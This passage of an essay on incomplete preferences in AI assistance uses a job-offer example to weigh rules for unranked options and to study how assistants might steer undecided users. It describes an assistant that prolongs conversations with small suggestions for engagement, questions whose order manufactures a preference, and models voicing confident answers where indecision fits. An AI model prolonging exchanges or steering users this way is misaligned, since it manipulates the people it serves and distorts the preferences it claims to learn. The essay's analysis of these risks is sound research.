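People may also abstain because they are lazy. The learner can use easy pairs like A+ and A to catch those who answer "incomparable" without thinking, but not those who answer easy questions honestly and skip the hard ones to save effort. In the four-answer model, β is a general tendency to say "incomparable" and γ is sensitivity to conflict. To separate them, the learner can present the same trade-off at two sizes, such as a gain of 4 points against a loss of 4, and then 8 against 8. A person who skips questions out of habit should do so equally often for both, while the model predicts that a person with conflicting values will abstain more often for the larger one. Paying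 people for their time instead of per answer would also reduce the reward for skipping.

### What should a system do about an unranked pair?

Suppose an assistant handles Beth's job applications and can accept an offer for her. If A, A+ and B are all open, it can turn down A immediately, because A+ is better on both evaluations. Choosing between A and B is hard.

| Rule | What the assistant does with A and B | Main risk |
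| --- | --- | --- |
| Act only when all evaluations agree | does not choose between them | both offers lapse |
| Ask | asks Beth which she prefers | she makes up an answer |
| Wait | requests another week | she is no closer to a ranking next week |
| Keep options open | takes the job that is easier to leave | ease of leaving decides the matter |
| Follow a default | takes the first offer, or keeps her current job | whoever sets the default makes the choice |
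| Return the choice | sends her both offers without a recommendation | she wanted help |

The first rule could leave a learner unable to act. If a job's scores on different evaluations were independent, two evaluations would agree on which of two random jobs was better half the time, three would agree a quarter of the time, and ten would agree about one time in 500. Real evaluations are correlated, so agreement would fall more slowly. Still, as a learner adds candidate utilities to be safe, the rule will permit fewer and fewer actions.

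The objection is much weaker once doing nothing counts as an option. If both offers lapse, Beth has no job, which scores 2 on each evaluation. A and B both score higher on both evaluations, so the rule requires the assistant to accept one of them but allows either. Similarly, if a kidney would otherwise go to waste, tossing a coin between two patients is better than giving it to neither. Paralysis is a danger mainly when the status quo is unranked against the alternatives, for example if Beth already has a job that scores 7 on each evaluation.

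Whether the assistant should ask her depends on how likely she is to have an answer. Suppose the assistant is sure that one of the two evaluations is her true utility and gives each an even chance. Choosing after she answers is then worth 9.5 on average and choosing now 7.5, as when Ann waited to see which evaluation she would follow, so the question is worth 2 points. If the chance that she has a hidden ranking is one in four, and her answer is otherwise arbitrary, the question is worth half a point. The same calculation applies to waiting. If waiting another week lowers the result by half a point on each evaluation, it is worthwhile only if the chance that she finds such a ranking by then is above one in four.

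*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes an assistant that faces a similar trade-off. If asking has any downside and the assistant is certain of a person's utilities, it never asks, even if she never makes mistakes. The paper also warns of an incentive to prolong the exchange. An assistant that chooses suggestions only to maximize the chance that she accepts them may offer a series of small improvements when it could have proposed the best option at once. Companies that charge by use profit from the extra messages.

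When the paper allows for several utilities, it proves that no alternative is better on every utility than handing the decision back to a person who makes no errors. Suppose B is Beth's current job and the assistant could move her to A. The paper assumes that, if the assistant hands the decision back, she keeps B unless A is better. Neither job beats the other, so she would keep B, and the assistant may either hand the decision back or move her to A. A designer who wants the assistant to hand it back has to add that as a separate rule.

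Keeping options open makes sense mainly when Beth may later form a ranking. If B's employer would still hire her in six months and A's would not, she could try A first and keep the chance of B. The assistant should tell her that this is why it suggests A, or she may assume it thinks A is the better job.

Defaults are easy to use, and one that favours her current job protects her from ending up with a worse job through a series of swaps. They are also easy to abuse. In Lorain County, candidates gained about 3 percentage points from being listed first. A formula can also serve as a default. Beresteanu and Rigotti consider choosing the option with the smaller maximum regret, meaning the most she could lose by not having picked the other one. Between A and B, the maximum regret is 4 points whichever she takes. Between A+ and B, it is 3.5 if she takes A+ and 4.5 if she takes B, so a small raise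 is enough for the rule to pick A+. The rule gives her a ranking she didn't have and, like the cautious rule, needs a common scale for the two evaluations.

Returning the choice respects her authority over her own life and seems the best final step for a career decision, but it suits some other decisions less well. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people sometimes choose a coin flip to avoid making a difficult decision, and perhaps to avoid responsibility for it. If a hospital official has asked for a lottery between two patients, a system that keeps returning the question to her is ignoring her instruction.

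With Beth, the assistant could reasonably start by removing every option that both evaluations reject, including inaction. It would then ask her once, stating the trade-off plainly and including "I can't rank these" among the answers. If she gives that answer, the assistant should tell her the deadline and leave the choice to her. It could also agree with her beforehand on what to do if the deadline passes.

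### Is there a ranking to find?

How long the assistant should keep asking depends on an older dispute. On one view, Beth has a ranking that she hasn't noticed yet. Standard models of AI assistance are based on this view, since in them the person knows her utility and the system has to learn it. If this view is right, more questions are always informative, and the only reason to stop is the burden of asking and answering them.

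On another view, nothing in her mind settles the answer beforehand, so she has to decide. Ruth Chang has argued that when two options are on a par, a person can commit to one and thereby give herself a reason for it that she didn't have before. If Chang is right, someone can become a clarinettist without having discovered that music was better for her all along. An assistant could help by describing what each life would involve, but it couldn't make the commitment for her.

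A third view, Sen's assertive incompleteness, is that some gaps in a ranking are permanent and need no repair. Beth can take job B, do it well, and still think neither job was better. A learner that kept pressing her for a ranking would be asking for something that doesn't exist, and she might eventually invent one to stop the questions.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI systems should aim to maximize human preferences at all. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* notes this challenge but does not try to settle it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather hold a system to standards that fit its role. A careers adviser can help Beth without knowing which job she prefers, and can fail her by pushing one job even if she ends up taking it.

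Evidence about a particular person makes the three views easier to tell apart. If Beth remains undecided after a raise of three points, she is unlikely to have a hidden ranking in which A and B are nearly equal. Further questions are unlikely to help if she says she has thought about the choice for a month and expects no change, but they might help if she says she has never considered what the hours would be like.

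An assistant that helps her form a preference may end up choosing it for her. Suppose she acts on whichever consideration is most on her mind. She will lean towards A if the assistant first asks about salary, and towards B if it first asks about her evenings. Either way, the assistant may record a ranking that its own question produced. A company that rewards the assistant for ending indecision quickly will make this more likely, even if nobody intends it.

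A developer could detect such steering with the Ohio method, by randomizing which topic comes first and comparing the results. If 70 percent of users chose A after starting with salary and 45 percent did after starting with free time, then at least 25 percent had no ranking firm enough to keep topic order from changing their choice. If the gap disappeared once everyone had discussed both topics, the conversation would look more like help than steering.

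Confident advice can also steer someone who is undecided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared language models with people on kidney dilemmas and found that the models expressed indecision far less often, even when the task explicitly allowed them to abstain. Newer models than those it tested may behave differently. A person who can't decide between two patients and gets a firm answer from a model that rarely expresses indecision may conclude that her doubt was a mistake.

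Asking people afterwards whether they are happy with the result won't reliably reveal whether an assistant steered them. If Beth commits herself to job A, she may come to care more about what A offers and be glad she took it. If the assistant had nudged her towards B, she might have been just as glad about B. A learner that trains on her later satisfaction would conclude in both cases that it had found her true ranking. To avoid this, it should record that she had no ranking when it made its suggestion.
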